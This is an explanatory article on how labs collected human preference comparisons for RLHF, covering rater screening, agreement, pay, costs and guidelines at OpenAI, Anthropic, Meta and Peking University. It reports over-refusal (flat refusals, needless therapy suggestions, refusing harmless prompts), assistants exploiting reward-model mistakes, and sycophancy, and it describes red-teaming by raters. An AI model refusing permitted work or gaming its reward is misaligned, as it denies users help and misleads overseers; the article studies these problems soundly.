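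The screening test did not clearly make raters more consistent. For part of the evaluation, Ouyang and colleagues hired another group from the same suppliers without screening them. These raters agreed with each other 77.3% of the time, compared with 72.6% for the screened team, and preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3 about as often. Screening may still have been worthwhile, since its main purpose was to find people who notice harmful content, and overall agreement is a poor measure of that.

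OpenAI kept the team small so that researchers could communicate closely with full-time raters. The raters ranked answers to about 51,000 prompts for reward model training and validation, or nearly 1,300 each. When each rater does so much more work than NVIDIA's did, a lab can justify spending hours on training and individual feedback.

The drawback of a small team is that a few people's preferences shape the model. Of the 19 raters who answered a voluntary survey, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. To test how much individual taste mattered, the researchers divided the raters into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. The models correctly predicted the choices of those four groups 72.4% of the time and those of the fifth group 69.6% of the time. The raters evidently had similar preferences, but they had all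 passed the same test and followed the same guidelines, so the small gap is weak evidence that other people would share those preferences.

InstructGPT's raters also saved time by ranking between four and nine answers to each prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, which is six for four answers and 36 for nine. The 33,207 training prompts therefore produced between 199,000 and 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. These pairs give less information than the same number of separate judgments, because some follow from others. If a rater puts A above B and B above C, the ranking already implies A above C.

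When the researchers mixed all the pairs together, the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. They solved this by processing all the pairs from one prompt together and averaging their losses:

loss = −[2 / (K(K − 1))] × Σ log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) )

The sum runs over every pair in the ranking, where a is the higher-ranked answer and b is the lower. Each prompt then has the same weight, whether the rater ranked four answers or nine. Anyone comparing this dataset's size with others should count prompts as well as pairs.

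### Guidelines for conflicting goals

Raters can check a summary against its source text, but an answer to an arbitrary request can be good in one way and bad in another. Under InstructGPT's guidelines for the final evaluations, raters consider whether an answer is helpful, truthful and harmless. The guidelines also cover what to do when these goals conflict.

Under the guidelines, raters should usually favour the more truthful and harmless answer over the more helpful one. They should choose the more helpful answer only if it is much more helpful, it is only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject is not a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. If two answers are about equally helpful but have different faults, raters should give the lower rank to the one more likely to harm the user, or mark a tie if they can't tell which that is. For borderline cases, the guidelines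 suggest that raters imagine which answer they would rather get from a customer assistant.

If someone asks how to remove a wine stain, raters following the guidelines would prefer an answer that gives eight useful methods but gets a small detail wrong over one that gives a single correct method. If the question were about the dose of a medicine, they would prefer the shorter, correct answer.

For the training data, OpenAI asked raters to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. To train the model to refuse harmful requests, OpenAI would have had to decide which requests to refuse, and the right answer varies between applications. Training it to refuse could also have produced a model that refused innocent requests. The researchers left these decisions for later work. In the final evaluations, they asked raters to put truthfulness and harmlessness first because those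 were what they really cared about.

The training labels therefore rewarded behaviour that the final evaluations could penalize. The finished model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm. When the researchers told it to be as biased as possible, it wrote more toxic text than GPT-3 models of the same size. Better raters would not have prevented this, since they would still have followed training guidelines that favoured helpful answers. A lab that later changes its priorities may have to pay for new labels wherever the old and new rules lead to different choices.

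Smaller instructions can also affect the model. OpenAI told raters to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and the researchers suspect that this is partly why InstructGPT hedged too much. For example, its answer to a question about what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed was that nobody could accurately predict the result.

The researchers revised the guidelines throughout the project. At first they asked raters whether an answer was "potentially harmful", but this required too much guessing about how someone might use the text. They replaced it with narrower questions, such as whether the answer contained violent content or encouraged self-harm. In a voluntary survey, all 19 respondents said the instructions made their task clear. Raters still disagreed on about a quarter of comparisons, so clear instructions evidently don't remove differences in judgment.

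### What the budget ruled out

The summarization training data took thousands of hours of raters' time and a great deal of researchers' time. At 2,000 hours, the low end of that range, each comparison would have taken just under two minutes on average.

Raters could have spent the same hours writing good summaries for the model to imitate, instead of comparing the model's own. Stiennon and colleagues considered testing this prohibitively expensive, since it would have required about as much labelling time again. They showed that training on comparisons beat imitating summaries taken from Reddit, but those summaries were often poor, so the project couldn't show whether comparisons were the best use of raters' time.

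OpenAI ran a smaller version of the test a year later. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) employed many of the same raters to summarize short passages from books. Each summary took about 6.5 minutes, including 2.5 minutes to read the passage. A comparison took only 1.8 minutes on average, because raters usually made three comparisons for each passage they read.

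A model trained on 5,000 written summaries and 5,000 comparisons performed about as well as one trained on 10,000 written summaries. At the measured speeds, the mixed dataset takes about 690 hours to produce, compared with 1,080 hours for the written summaries alone. A model trained on 10,000 of each clearly outperformed one trained on 20,000 written summaries, and its data takes about 1,380 hours to produce instead of 2,170. Comparisons were therefore the better use of raters' time once the model had enough examples to imitate. These results come from one task and a few training runs, so the point at which comparisons become worthwhile could be quite different elsewhere.

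Ouyang and colleagues say most InstructGPT comparisons had only one label because of cost, though they describe the project as cheap compared with training GPT-3. More labels per comparison could have identified the prompts on which raters consistently disagreed. With only one, the data doesn't distinguish disputed answers from obvious ones, and the reward model learns something close to the average rater's preference. The researchers note that this average may be the wrong target when, for example, a text mainly affects a minority group whose members see it differently.

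## Anthropic, 2022: lightly screened raters and weekly model updates

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, prioritized volume over the careful labeling that OpenAI had favored. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe collecting about 162,000 comparisons while hardly checking the labels. They expected a large, varied dataset to give as good a return as a smaller, more thoroughly validated one.

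Raters held open-ended conversations, mostly with 52-billion-parameter models. At each turn they wrote a message, saw two answers and chose one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Anthropic kept only comparisons in which the rater's stated preference was stronger than the weakest option.

The task had two versions. For the helpfulness data, raters asked for help with anything that could be done in text and chose the more helpful and honest answer. For the harmlessness data, they tried to provoke bad behaviour (red-teaming) and chose the more harmful answer.

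### Choosing raters by how they write

Anthropic first opened the work to people in the United States who held Amazon Mechanical Turk's "Masters" qualification. Roughly 20 of them produced about 80% of the data. The researchers read these people's conversations, looking for sophistication and variety, and kept the best writers. They guessed that someone who wrote well and led the model into interesting discussions would also be a good judge of its answers.

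Spot-checking the raters' writing took little time. A researcher can quickly see that someone keeps asking the same question, but checking a label requires reading both answers and deciding which is better. The researchers also started with the most prolific raters, so very few reviews covered most of the data.

The project eventually had about 30 "select" workers, half of them from Upwork. Researchers talked to them daily on Slack, announcing tasks and discussing difficult cases. A larger group of Mechanical Turk workers mainly did red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

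Bai and colleagues hoped to benefit from the wisdom of the crowd, but they relied mostly on a small group of raters. If 20 people produced 80% of the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons in the first stage, they averaged about 1,760 each, close to the average for OpenAI's summarization raters. Most of the variety in the data must have come from the topics they chose.

Gold questions and shared comparisons, the usual quality checks, require several people to judge the same answers, so they did not suit a task in which each rater had a different conversation. Anthropic tried having raters review one another's choices. Raters who raised difficult topics often got lower agreement scores because the answers they compared were harder to tell apart, so the check penalized the people Anthropic most wanted to keep. Anthropic also considered judging raters by their performance as reviewers, but this matched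 poorly with the researchers' own impressions of who wrote good conversations.

### Pay per task and pay per hour

Anthropic paid Mechanical Turk workers by the task and Upwork workers by the hour. The select group had similar numbers of each, but the Mechanical Turk workers produced 80–85% of its comparisons in a typical week, or four to six times as many per person. They signed up for more work and earned more per hour if they finished each conversation quickly. The researchers found it easier to encourage very high-quality conversations on Upwork, where taking time to think did not reduce a rater's hourly pay.

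*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) gives the pay rates for Anthropic's red-teaming. Mechanical Turk workers received $7.50 to $9.50 for five conversations and could complete at least two such sets an hour, earning $15 to $19 or more. Upwork workers received $20 an hour. With four comparisons per conversation, the Mechanical Turk rate works out to 38 to 48 cents per comparison. At that rate, all 162,000 comparisons would have cost about $61,000 to $77,000 in wages, before marketplace fees. This estimate is rough because the helpfulness tasks may have paid differently and shorter conversations would raise the cost per comparison.

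Paying by the task also means that raters earn less per hour when the model is slow. In the second stage of the project, the system wrote several answers and scored them all before showing any text, so raters had to wait. Suppose a set of 20 comparisons pays $8.50 and takes 30 minutes, which is $17 an hour. If each pair of answers takes 20 seconds longer to appear, the set takes almost 37 minutes and the rate falls to $13.91, below California's $15 minimum wage at the time. The buyer would have to pay $10.39 per set to restore the $17 rate. Anthropic learned of the delays from its raters and increased their pay. It also often gave Mechanical Turk workers bonuses when they lost time to technical faults.

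### What 63% agreement allowed

Anthropic's researchers agreed with their raters on about 63% of comparisons, well below the 73–77% at OpenAI. They measured this on about 320 comparisons, so the margin of error is about five percentage points.

If researchers choose the right answer 84% of the time, as in the earlier example, and errors are independent, 63% agreement with them means that raters choose it about 69% of the time. The same calculation gives about 84% for the 73% agreement that OpenAI estimated across its summarization training data. Some of the gap may reflect harder comparisons, because both answers often came from the same model, and OpenAI's researchers had also found it harder to agree on such pairs. Bai and colleagues also suspect that their sample was unrepresentative, because their reward model was several points less accurate on it than on the full test set.

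A reward model can learn from labels this noisy if the errors are random. Suppose 90% of careful raters would prefer answer A, but a quarter of all labels are flipped at random. Then 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 70% of labels favour A. With enough data, the reward model still ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between their scores shrinks from 2.2 to 0.85, so its predictions are less confident.

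*Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) tested this by flipping labels in several preference datasets, including Anthropic's. Reward models were fairly robust to the flips, but their predictions moved towards 50% faster on Anthropic's data than on most of the others. The researchers take this as a sign that Anthropic's labels were already noisier.

Anthropic's results fit this account. The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the raters did, as it would if training had averaged out some of the raters' mistakes. It also chose the intended answer 86% of the time, compared with an average of 75% for people, on a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written to test for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The largest assistants also became more truthful on a standard benchmark and did better on most tests of general knowledge and reasoning,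 none of which relied on the raters' opinions.

The raters preferred the final assistant's answers to those of professional writers 56% of the time. This is weaker evidence because the raters came from the same pool as the people who supplied the training labels. The researchers also thought many of the writers' questions were too easy.

More labels would not have corrected the mistakes that raters shared. The detailed instructions warned that the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites, yet raters often preferred answers with broken links. The reward model also gave confident answers high scores too readily. In its worst error on the written test, it scored an explanation of American presidential elections with the wrong number of electors far above an honest admission of ignorance.

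Raters' preference for answers that agreed with the user seems to have been a smaller problem. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) found that matching the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer raters chose in the helpfulness data. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to grade how far each answer in Anthropic's dataset agreed with the user. The preferred answer was more agreeable in 35.5% of pairs and less agreeable in 24.9%. The gap was wider for correct factual claims (14.5 points) than for invalid moral or interpersonal claims (3.4 points), so much of the preference was for warranted agreement.

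Anthropic's light checking was therefore good enough to train a generally helpful assistant, but not a reliably accurate one. It is harder to say whether stricter checking would have been better value. *Scalable Valuation of Human Feedback through Provably Robust Model Alignment* (2025) estimates that about 25% of the labels are noise, and reports that removing suspect labels worked better than training on all of them with a noise-tolerant method. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) estimates 39%. Both figures come from algorithms that flag suspicious labels, and the gap between them shows how much the estimate depends on the algorithm.

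Buying more data had limited returns too. For the helpfulness data, Bai and colleagues fitted this formula for the reward model's accuracy, where P is its number of parameters and D the number of comparisons:

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

If the logarithms are natural, doubling the data adds about one percentage point, almost the same as OpenAI found for summaries.

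### Five weeks of updates

Anthropic collected the data in three stages, each with better models than the last.

| Stage | What raters talked to | Helpfulness comparisons | Red-team comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to act as if it had just read examples of good conversations | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Rejection sampling | The same kind of model, with a reward model picking the best of (usually) 16 answers | 52,000 | 2,000 |
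| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated roughly weekly | 22,000 | 0 |

The online stage lasted about five weeks. Anthropic gave raters its best current models, added the new comparisons to all the earlier ones, and trained new reward models and assistants from scratch. It then gave raters the new assistants and repeated the process. Anthropic called this "iterated online" training, though it was batched collection in OpenAI's sense.

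A weekly cycle needs far fewer people than a 30-minute one. The stage produced about 4,400 usable comparisons a week. At 90 seconds each, that is 110 hours of work, or less than four hours for each of the 30 select workers. Even if conversations took twice as long, the group could have kept up part-time.

The researchers made the updates to collect labels on better answers than the reward model had been trained on. To show why the reward model needed these labels, they split their earlier data in half and trained a reward model on each half. They then trained an assistant to maximize one reward model's score and scored its answers with the other. The two scores rose together until the assistant had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the independent one, a sign that the assistant was exploiting the first model's particular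 mistakes.

Reinforcement learning also tends to make a model's answers more alike. To keep the data varied, Anthropic deployed several versions of the assistant at once, which let raters compare the versions directly.

Comparisons became harder as the models improved. The final reward model predicted raters' choices 74% of the time on the base data, 70% on the rejection sampling data and 67% on the online data. It also overestimated how much raters would prefer the newer assistants, partly because it scored single replies to old conversations, while raters had new ones. A lab that updates its model every week therefore still has to pay people to check whether the updates are improvements.

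### Did the fresh data help?

Raters clearly preferred the online assistant to one trained only on data from the first two stages. But the online assistant had about 20% more data and better training settings, so Anthropic ran a fairer test. It trained two assistants with identical settings, one on the 44,000 base helpfulness comparisons and the other on the same number drawn equally from the three stages, about 15,000 from each. Raters clearly preferred the assistant trained on the mixture.

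This is good evidence that comparisons between better answers are more useful than the same number of comparisons between early ones. It is much weaker evidence about weekly updates, because only a third of the mixture came from the online stage. Rejection sampling supplied another third without any reinforcement learning, and the test did not include an assistant trained only on base and rejection sampling data, so the benefit of the last five weeks might have been large or close to zero.

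The raters changed during the project as well. Bai and colleagues think the raters' quality probably improved, which would make the later labels better regardless of which model produced the answers. During the online stage, Upwork workers could also rewrite an answer, and Anthropic stored their version as preferred to the original. This affected less than 10% of the online data, but it added human writing that the base data lacked. Each assistant was also trained on prompts from its own dataset, so the two differed in their prompts as well as their labels.

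### The red-team instruction

Anthropic's most expensive mistake was in its red-teaming instructions, which told raters to choose the more harmful of two answers. This made sense for finding weaknesses, since seeing two answers at every turn gave a rater twice as many chances to catch the model misbehaving, and the rater could then pursue whatever had worked. For training, Anthropic treated the other answer as the preferred one.

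Suppose a rater asks for help with robbing a bank. One answer declines and explains why, and the other suggests some tools. The rater picks the second answer, and training correctly favors the refusal. But the conversation continues from the answer about tools, so the next two answers both come after the assistant has agreed to help. Nobody finds out what the rater would have said to the refusal, or how the assistant should have responded to that message. With two answers per turn, there are eight possible routes to the fourth comparison, and raters were told to take the most harmful one.

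As a result, the model learned from the data what to avoid, but little about how to handle a harmful request well. A flat refusal was easy to learn and earned a high score. Some early assistants recommended therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Anthropic partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, but the researchers had wanted an assistant that could explain its objections and perhaps talk the user out of a harmful plan.

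Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues later read 4,200 of the conversations that the released dataset marks as harmless for *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024). Only 11.8% ended with the assistant declining or giving a useful explanation of the harm. In 44.5% the assistant was harmless only because it had failed to give a sensible answer, and in 43.7% it was still harmful, though less so than in the alternative. The team also trained three small, older models, which refused about 0.1% of safe requests when trained on the helpfulness data alone and between 16% and 34% when trained on the full dataset. Larger models may be less affected, since Bai and colleagues found that their larger models were less sensitive to the mix of helpful and harmless data.

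Better labels can't repair this dataset. Reversing them would teach the model to prefer harmful answers, and more careful raters judging the same pairs would still often have to choose between two poor answers. Filtering would leave only about 5,000 good examples if the audit's 11.8% holds for all 42,000 conversations in that part of the release. The dataset lacks what follows a good answer, so someone has to continue the conversations from there.

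At the rates above, collecting another 44,000 red-team comparisons would have cost only about $17,000 to $21,000 in wages. Anthropic would also have had to redesign the task, run the models again and retrain the assistant. Writing clear instructions would have taken some work, because raters in early trials got confused when they were asked to provoke harmful behaviour and then choose the least harmful answer. Anthropic had five chances to try a new version during the weekly updates, but it collected no red-team data in that stage.

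The raters' prompts were still useful because new answers can be sampled for old prompts. Anthropic reused them later that year in *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), which replaced the human harmlessness labels with a model's judgments.

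## Meta's Llama 2, 2023: 1.4 million comparisons in weekly batches

*LLAMA 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023) describes how Meta worked with outside vendors to collect 1,418,091 comparisons, almost nine times as many as Anthropic's project had collected a year earlier. Meta used them to train Llama 2-Chat, a family of chat models with up to 70 billion parameters. No major lab has described a larger collection in as much detail.

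### One prompt, two answers

Raters wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose the better one. They could not declare a tie, but they graded their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better (which also covered "unsure"). To make the two answers less alike, Meta generated them with different variants of the model and different amounts of randomness.

Meta's raters compared pairs of answers, while InstructGPT's had ranked longer lists. Meta chose pairs mainly because it wanted as many different prompts as possible, and raters can cover more prompts in an hour by comparing pairs than by ranking lists. Meta left tests of other formats for later work.

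Meta screened its raters more formally than Anthropic had. Candidates took four tests, on language skills, sensitive topics, judging answers and writing them. To pass the test on judging answers, they had to match the researchers on at least 27 of 31 questions, or 87%. Someone who agreed with the researchers 73% of the time, as OpenAI's raters did on real comparisons, would pass only about one time in 20. So the questions must have been much clearer than ordinary comparisons, or Meta would have turned almost everyone away. A test like this can show that candidates understand the guidelines, but it reveals little about how they will judge close cases.

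Content managers also reviewed the raters' work, fixing small errors and rejecting anything that needed major changes. Their checklist included grammar, spelling and following the prompt's instructions, so it suited written answers better than comparisons. Meta published agreement figures only for its final evaluations, so agreement on its training labels can't be compared with OpenAI's 73% or Anthropic's 63%.

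### Separate rules for helpfulness and safety

Meta collected comparisons for helpfulness and safety separately, with different guidelines for each. The two goals can conflict, since detailed instructions for making a bomb might help the person who asked for them but are unsafe. InstructGPT's raters had guidelines for weighing such conflicts. In Meta's helpfulness collection, raters judged how well an answer met the request. In the safety collection, they wrote prompts intended to provoke bad behaviour and chose the safer answer, which avoided the problems caused by Anthropic's instruction to choose the more harmful one.

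Meta then trained a separate reward model for each goal. In the safety collection, raters also marked whether each answer was safe, and the results show that few of these comparisons had an obvious winner.

| Safety of the two answers | Share of safety comparisons | Reward model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred answer safe, other unsafe | 18% | 94.3% |
| Both safe | 47% | 56.9% |
| Both unsafe | 35% | 59.9% |

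In more than four fifths of cases, the reward model predicted the rater's choice only a little better than chance. The additional safety label was more useful. Training the reward model to separate safe answers from unsafe ones raised the share of unsafe answers it caught from 73.0% to 90.4%. Raters probably need a few seconds to add the label, since they have already read both answers.

The finished model wrongly refused about 0.05% of ordinary helpfulness prompts, but a much larger share of harmless prompts that looked dangerous, such as a request for a "Christmas Crack" recipe.

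### The weekly loop

Meta followed the batched approach that OpenAI had proposed in 2019, collecting labels on its latest models and retraining the reward models before each new version of Llama 2-Chat. It produced five main versions, RLHF-V1 to RLHF-V5, over 14 weekly batches, or about one every three weeks, so raters probably saw the same main version for several weeks at a time.

Through V4, Meta relied on rejection sampling, training the model on the answers that the reward model scored highest. It later added reinforcement learning. Meta applied rejection sampling only to the 70-billion-parameter model and trained the smaller models on that model's selected answers, so one set of comparisons could improve models of every size.

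In each new round, Meta included answers from both the new model and the previous one, so the raters' choices also provided a cheap test of whether the update was an improvement. Even so, V3, which had trained only on answers sampled from V2, became worse at writing rhyming poems. In response, Meta began including the best answers from all earlier versions in the training data.

The table gives the size of selected batches. Answer length is in tokens, which are word fragments averaging about three quarters of an English word.

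| Week | Comparisons | Running total | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,561 | 5,561 | 159 |
| 4 | 36,206 | 88,985 | 183 |
| 7 | 84,388 | 280,494 | 210 |
| 10 | 136,729 | 639,693 | 230 |
| 12 | 181,293 | 957,854 | 251 |
| 14 | 249,356 | 1,418,091 | 259 |

The last batch was 45 times the size of the first and 1.5 times the size of Anthropic's entire dataset. Touvron and colleagues credit the growth to new raters and to existing ones becoming more efficient. Output grew even though Meta made the work harder by moving from simple to more complex prompts and deliberately collecting more long conversations.

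A buyer who wants a million comparisons should therefore plan for a slow start. At the average pace of the first four weeks, Meta's collection would have taken more than a year. Because the pace grew, 45% of the labels arrived in the last three weeks, when the answers came from the best models. This kept much of the data fresh, but those answers were the hardest to tell apart.

### Closer pairs and weaker labels

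Meta held out 1,000 comparisons from each batch to test its reward models. The models' accuracy depended heavily on how strongly the rater preferred the chosen answer.

| Rater's grade | Helpfulness model on helpfulness data | Safety model on safety data |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better or unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |
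| All comparisons | 63.2% | 64.5% |

Suppose a lab wants to know which of two styles of answer people prefer. If each label favours the preferred style 80.7% of the time, the majority of five labels will be right about 95% of the time. If each label favours it only 54.7% of the time, the lab needs about 300 labels for the same reliability. Each label costs at least as much when the comparison is close, because the rater must still read both answers.

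This calculation uses the reward model's accuracy to measure how consistent the labels are. That may underestimate their consistency, because a reward model can also fail when it has not yet learned something that raters judge reliably. But in the lowest category the raters said they saw almost no difference, so label noise is probably the main reason for the model's errors there.

Touvron and colleagues report that as Llama 2-Chat improved, the share of comparisons marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically and the share marked "significantly better" fell. With earlier versions, raters often saw one good answer and one bad one, but later they tended to see two good ones. Each new label was therefore less informative on average, and longer answers also made it slower to produce.

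Meta tried to get more out of the grades by adding a margin, m, to the reward model's loss:

loss = −log σ( r(x, a) − r(x, b) − m )

In one version, the margin m was 1 for "significantly better" and fell in equal steps to 0 for the lowest grade. If the chosen answer already scores one point higher than the rejected one, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.69 with a margin of 1, so training with the margin pushes the scores further apart. The margin raised accuracy on helpfulness comparisons from 62.5% to 63.0%, using grades that raters had already supplied.

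The reward models kept improving as the dataset grew, with no sign of levelling off, which was a reason to buy more data. Touvron and colleagues also argue that a reward model's accuracy on pairs where one response is clearly better matters most for improving the chat model. If so, a lab should look for ways to show raters responses that differ more clearly, as well as paying for more labels.

### An estimate of the labour

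Touvron and colleagues do not say how long raters took or what they earned, so any figure for the labour is an estimate. Reading two answers of average length, about 350 words in total, takes almost a minute and a half. Raters also had to write the prompt, follow the conversation and choose between the answers. Three minutes per comparison would be quick, and ten would allow time to check facts.

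At five minutes each, 1,418,091 comparisons take about 118,000 hours before any checking. The table also covers the faster and slower cases. Its figures are based on a 30-hour week for each rater and the cost rates from the earlier base example, including pay of $30 an hour.

| Assumed minutes per comparison | Labelling hours | Raters needed in week 1 | Raters needed in week 14 | Estimated cost |
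|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 71,000 | 9 | 420 | $4.8 million |
| 5 | 118,000 | 15 | 690 | $8.0 million |
| 10 | 236,000 | 31 | 1,390 | $16.0 million |

The staffing columns leave out checkers and any work that Meta rejected. They also use the same time for every comparison, although raters became more efficient and the answers grew longer.

Collecting InstructGPT's data cost OpenAI little compared with training GPT-3, but the comparisons may have been a much larger share of Meta's spending on Llama 2. Pretraining the models took 3.3 million GPU hours. At an assumed $2 an hour, that would cost $6.6 million, about the same as the middle of the cost range for the comparisons.

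### Why Meta stopped buying demonstrations

Meta also paid people to write demonstrations, which are example answers for the model to imitate. Many of its researchers initially preferred paying for demonstrations over comparisons because a demonstration contains much more information. It gives the model a target for every word, while choosing between two answers and rating the strength of the preference on a four-point scale has only eight possible outcomes, or at most three bits of information.

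Meta began with millions of public examples, but got noticeably better results when it replaced them with several thousand high-quality demonstrations from its own vendors. The researchers then compared 180 human-written answers with the trained model's and found that the model's were often just as good. They stopped at 27,540 demonstrations and put more of the effort into comparisons. For safety, they switched to comparisons after only a few thousand demonstrations, because the model's safe answers were often more detailed than the average writer's.

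Most of the human work on Llama 2 almost certainly went into judging answers. The comparisons took an estimated 118,000 hours, and the 27,540 demonstrations would have taken less than a quarter of that even at an hour each.

Touvron and colleagues give two further reasons for preferring comparisons. Writers vary in skill, and a model trained to imitate them all learns from the worst answers too, while people are more consistent when they compare answers than when they write them. People can also recognize a better answer than they could write. The second reason is weaker for technical work, where a rater who could not write a correct proof may not notice a mistake in one.

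Meta did not publish a test in which it spent the same amount on each kind of data. OpenAI's experiment with book summaries remains stronger evidence of which kind improves a model more for the same money, and it also favoured comparisons once the model had enough examples to imitate.

Meta also found that demonstrations from different vendors and annotation platforms could lead to markedly different performance in the trained model. The researchers give no figures. Comparisons could easily have the same problem, and a buyer can check by training a small model on a sample from each vendor before placing a large order.

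### What changed with Llama 3

For Meta's next family of models, raters again held conversations, compared answers from two different models and graded their preference on four levels, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). This time Meta used the grades to filter the data, training only on comparisons graded "significantly better" or "better" and discarding the closer pairs. It also dropped the margin from the loss because the benefit had shrunk as the dataset grew.

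Filtering raises the cost of each usable comparison. In the earlier base example, a usable comparison costs $5.63 if 80% pass the checks, and $11.25 if half of those are then discarded as too close. OpenAI had found in 2020 that removing low-confidence labels made its reward model less accurate. Meta may have had enough data to discard some, or its close pairs may have been harder to judge than OpenAI's.

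Meta also let raters improve the answer they chose, either by editing it themselves or by telling the model how to revise it. The edited answer ranked above the chosen one, which ranked above the rejected one, so a single task could produce three pairs instead of one. Editing takes longer than choosing, but it can create a clear difference when the original answers are almost equally good.

Meta ran six rounds of collection and training. It trained the reward model on all the data that passed the filter, and the language model with DPO, mainly on the latest batches. Those batches contained answers from the best models of earlier rounds, so the data was slightly out of date by design. Meta also tried reinforcement learning but found that DPO needed less compute for large models and performed better, especially at following instructions.

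About 82% of the comparisons were for general English, and the rest covered coding, other languages, and reasoning and tool use. To give raters better answers to judge, Meta trained specialist models for code and for languages other than English. For tool use, it first taught the model the basics with synthetic data so raters would have fewer mistakes to correct.

Meta also used models for much of the writing that people had once done. It generated more than 2.7 million synthetic coding examples, which it said was cheaper than human annotation and not limited by the raters' expertise. People wrote only 2.4% of the examples used to teach the model to answer in other languages. Meta considered human annotation largely impractical for long documents. Its long-context training examples averaged about 38,000 tokens, which would take a person almost two hours to read before making a judgment.

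The Llama 3 report breaks the comparisons down by subject but gives no total, so nobody can make the same labour estimate for Llama 3. Meta disclosed even less about Llama 4. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what developers reveal about their data, calls that model's documentation vague and quotes a statement that language-model classifiers help select high-quality prompts and responses.

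### How quickly labels lose their value

Touvron and colleagues warned that a reward model's accuracy can fall quickly when the chat model changes. In work Meta later published on its AI characters, Nie and colleagues tested reward models on batches of comparisons collected about a month apart in late 2024. Some raters judged answers in existing conversations, while others chatted with the characters.

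| Reward model and test batch | Existing conversations | Live conversations |
|---|---|---|
| September model on September batch | 72.5% | 60.8% |
| September model on October batch | 57.2% | 50.3% |
| October model on October batch | 72.1% | 64.4% |

Within a month, the September model was no better than chance on live conversations. New labels restored its accuracy, but the next batch caused another drop. Some of the decline may reflect changes in what people talked about, since the product was also changing. Labels for factual answers may also stay useful longer than judgments of how engaging a character is.

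Old labels still had some value. Reward models trained on additional batches remained about as accurate on the earlier ones. Nie and colleagues attribute this to a decision to change the guidelines as little as possible, which kept labels from different months consistent.

Prompts also went out of date. Meta trained two models from the same starting point, one on prompts from recent conversations and the other on prompts from conversations with older versions of the model. In a test with real users, the model trained on recent prompts scored 10.6% higher on Meta's measure of how deeply people engaged.

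Meta could also get only so much improvement from one set of labels. On users' prompts, a reward model scored the 12th version's answers higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, an unusually high rate. Yet users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. Meta concluded that the new version had exploited mistakes in the reward model, and now aims to keep this rate below 65%. A lab that follows the same rule has to improve its model in smaller steps and collect new comparisons between them.

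By 2025, Meta was also learning from users' reactions to its general assistant, Meta AI. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave a reward model based on heart reactions a weight of 0.1 or 0.3. The helpfulness model, trained on paid raters' comparisons, kept a weight of 0.7.

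## BeaverTails and Safe RLHF, 2023: rewriting guidelines until labels pass inspection

Unlike Meta, a group at Peking University published how often its raters agreed with its researchers and what happened when labels failed inspection. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) is a dataset of answers to unsafe requests, with 333,963 safety labels and 361,903 comparisons for each of two qualities, helpfulness and harmlessness. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) used the same labelling method to train a chat model in *Safe RLHF*. In the first two weeks of the BeaverTails project, the researchers rejected every batch of labels.

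### An outside firm between researchers and raters

The group hired a Chinese labelling firm, AIJet Data, to recruit and manage the raters. The researchers had considered Mechanical Turk and Upwork, but wanted a local partner they could sign contracts with and meet in person. They also paid above the market rate so that AIJet could be selective. About 200 people took a test, and the 70 who stayed had matched at least 90% of the researchers' answers. They worked eight hours a day on weekdays for an estimated $7.02 to $9.09 an hour, about two to two and a half times Beijing's minimum wage. (Dai and colleagues compare the same pay with the local average wage, but their ratios match the minimum wage.)

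The researchers had no direct contact with the raters. AIJet's quality team collected the raters' questions and discussed them with the researchers almost daily in April and May. The written guidelines mattered more than at OpenAI because every explanation passed through another company.

A team of 70 works 2,800 hours a week. If everyone was working from the start, the two weeks of rejected work took 5,600 hours and cost $39,000 to $51,000 in wages alone.

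### Where the first guidelines failed

Most of the prompts came from Anthropic's red-teaming data, and a small open model, Alpaca-7B, wrote the answers. At first, raters labeled each answer safe or unsafe and, in the same pass, ranked the answers to each prompt by helpfulness and by harmlessness. Every safe answer had to rank above every unsafe one, so a wrong safety label could invalidate the whole ranking. The researchers disputed so many safety labels that they could not use a large portion of the rankings.

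One dispute was about whether an answer had to be correct to count as harmless. Under the revised guidelines, correctness matters only where a mistake affects personal safety, law or morality. In one of their examples, someone asks what happened on January 6th and the model describes an election in Ukraine. The answer is wrong, but raters should mark it safe. Raters should mark an answer unsafe if it states that drunk driving is illegal but advises the user to drive slowly when drunk.

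The other main dispute was over controversial subjects such as marijuana legalization and gun control. The revised guidelines call for a neutral answer that presents both sides, and classify strong personal opinions, such as an argument for legalizing marijuana, as unsafe.

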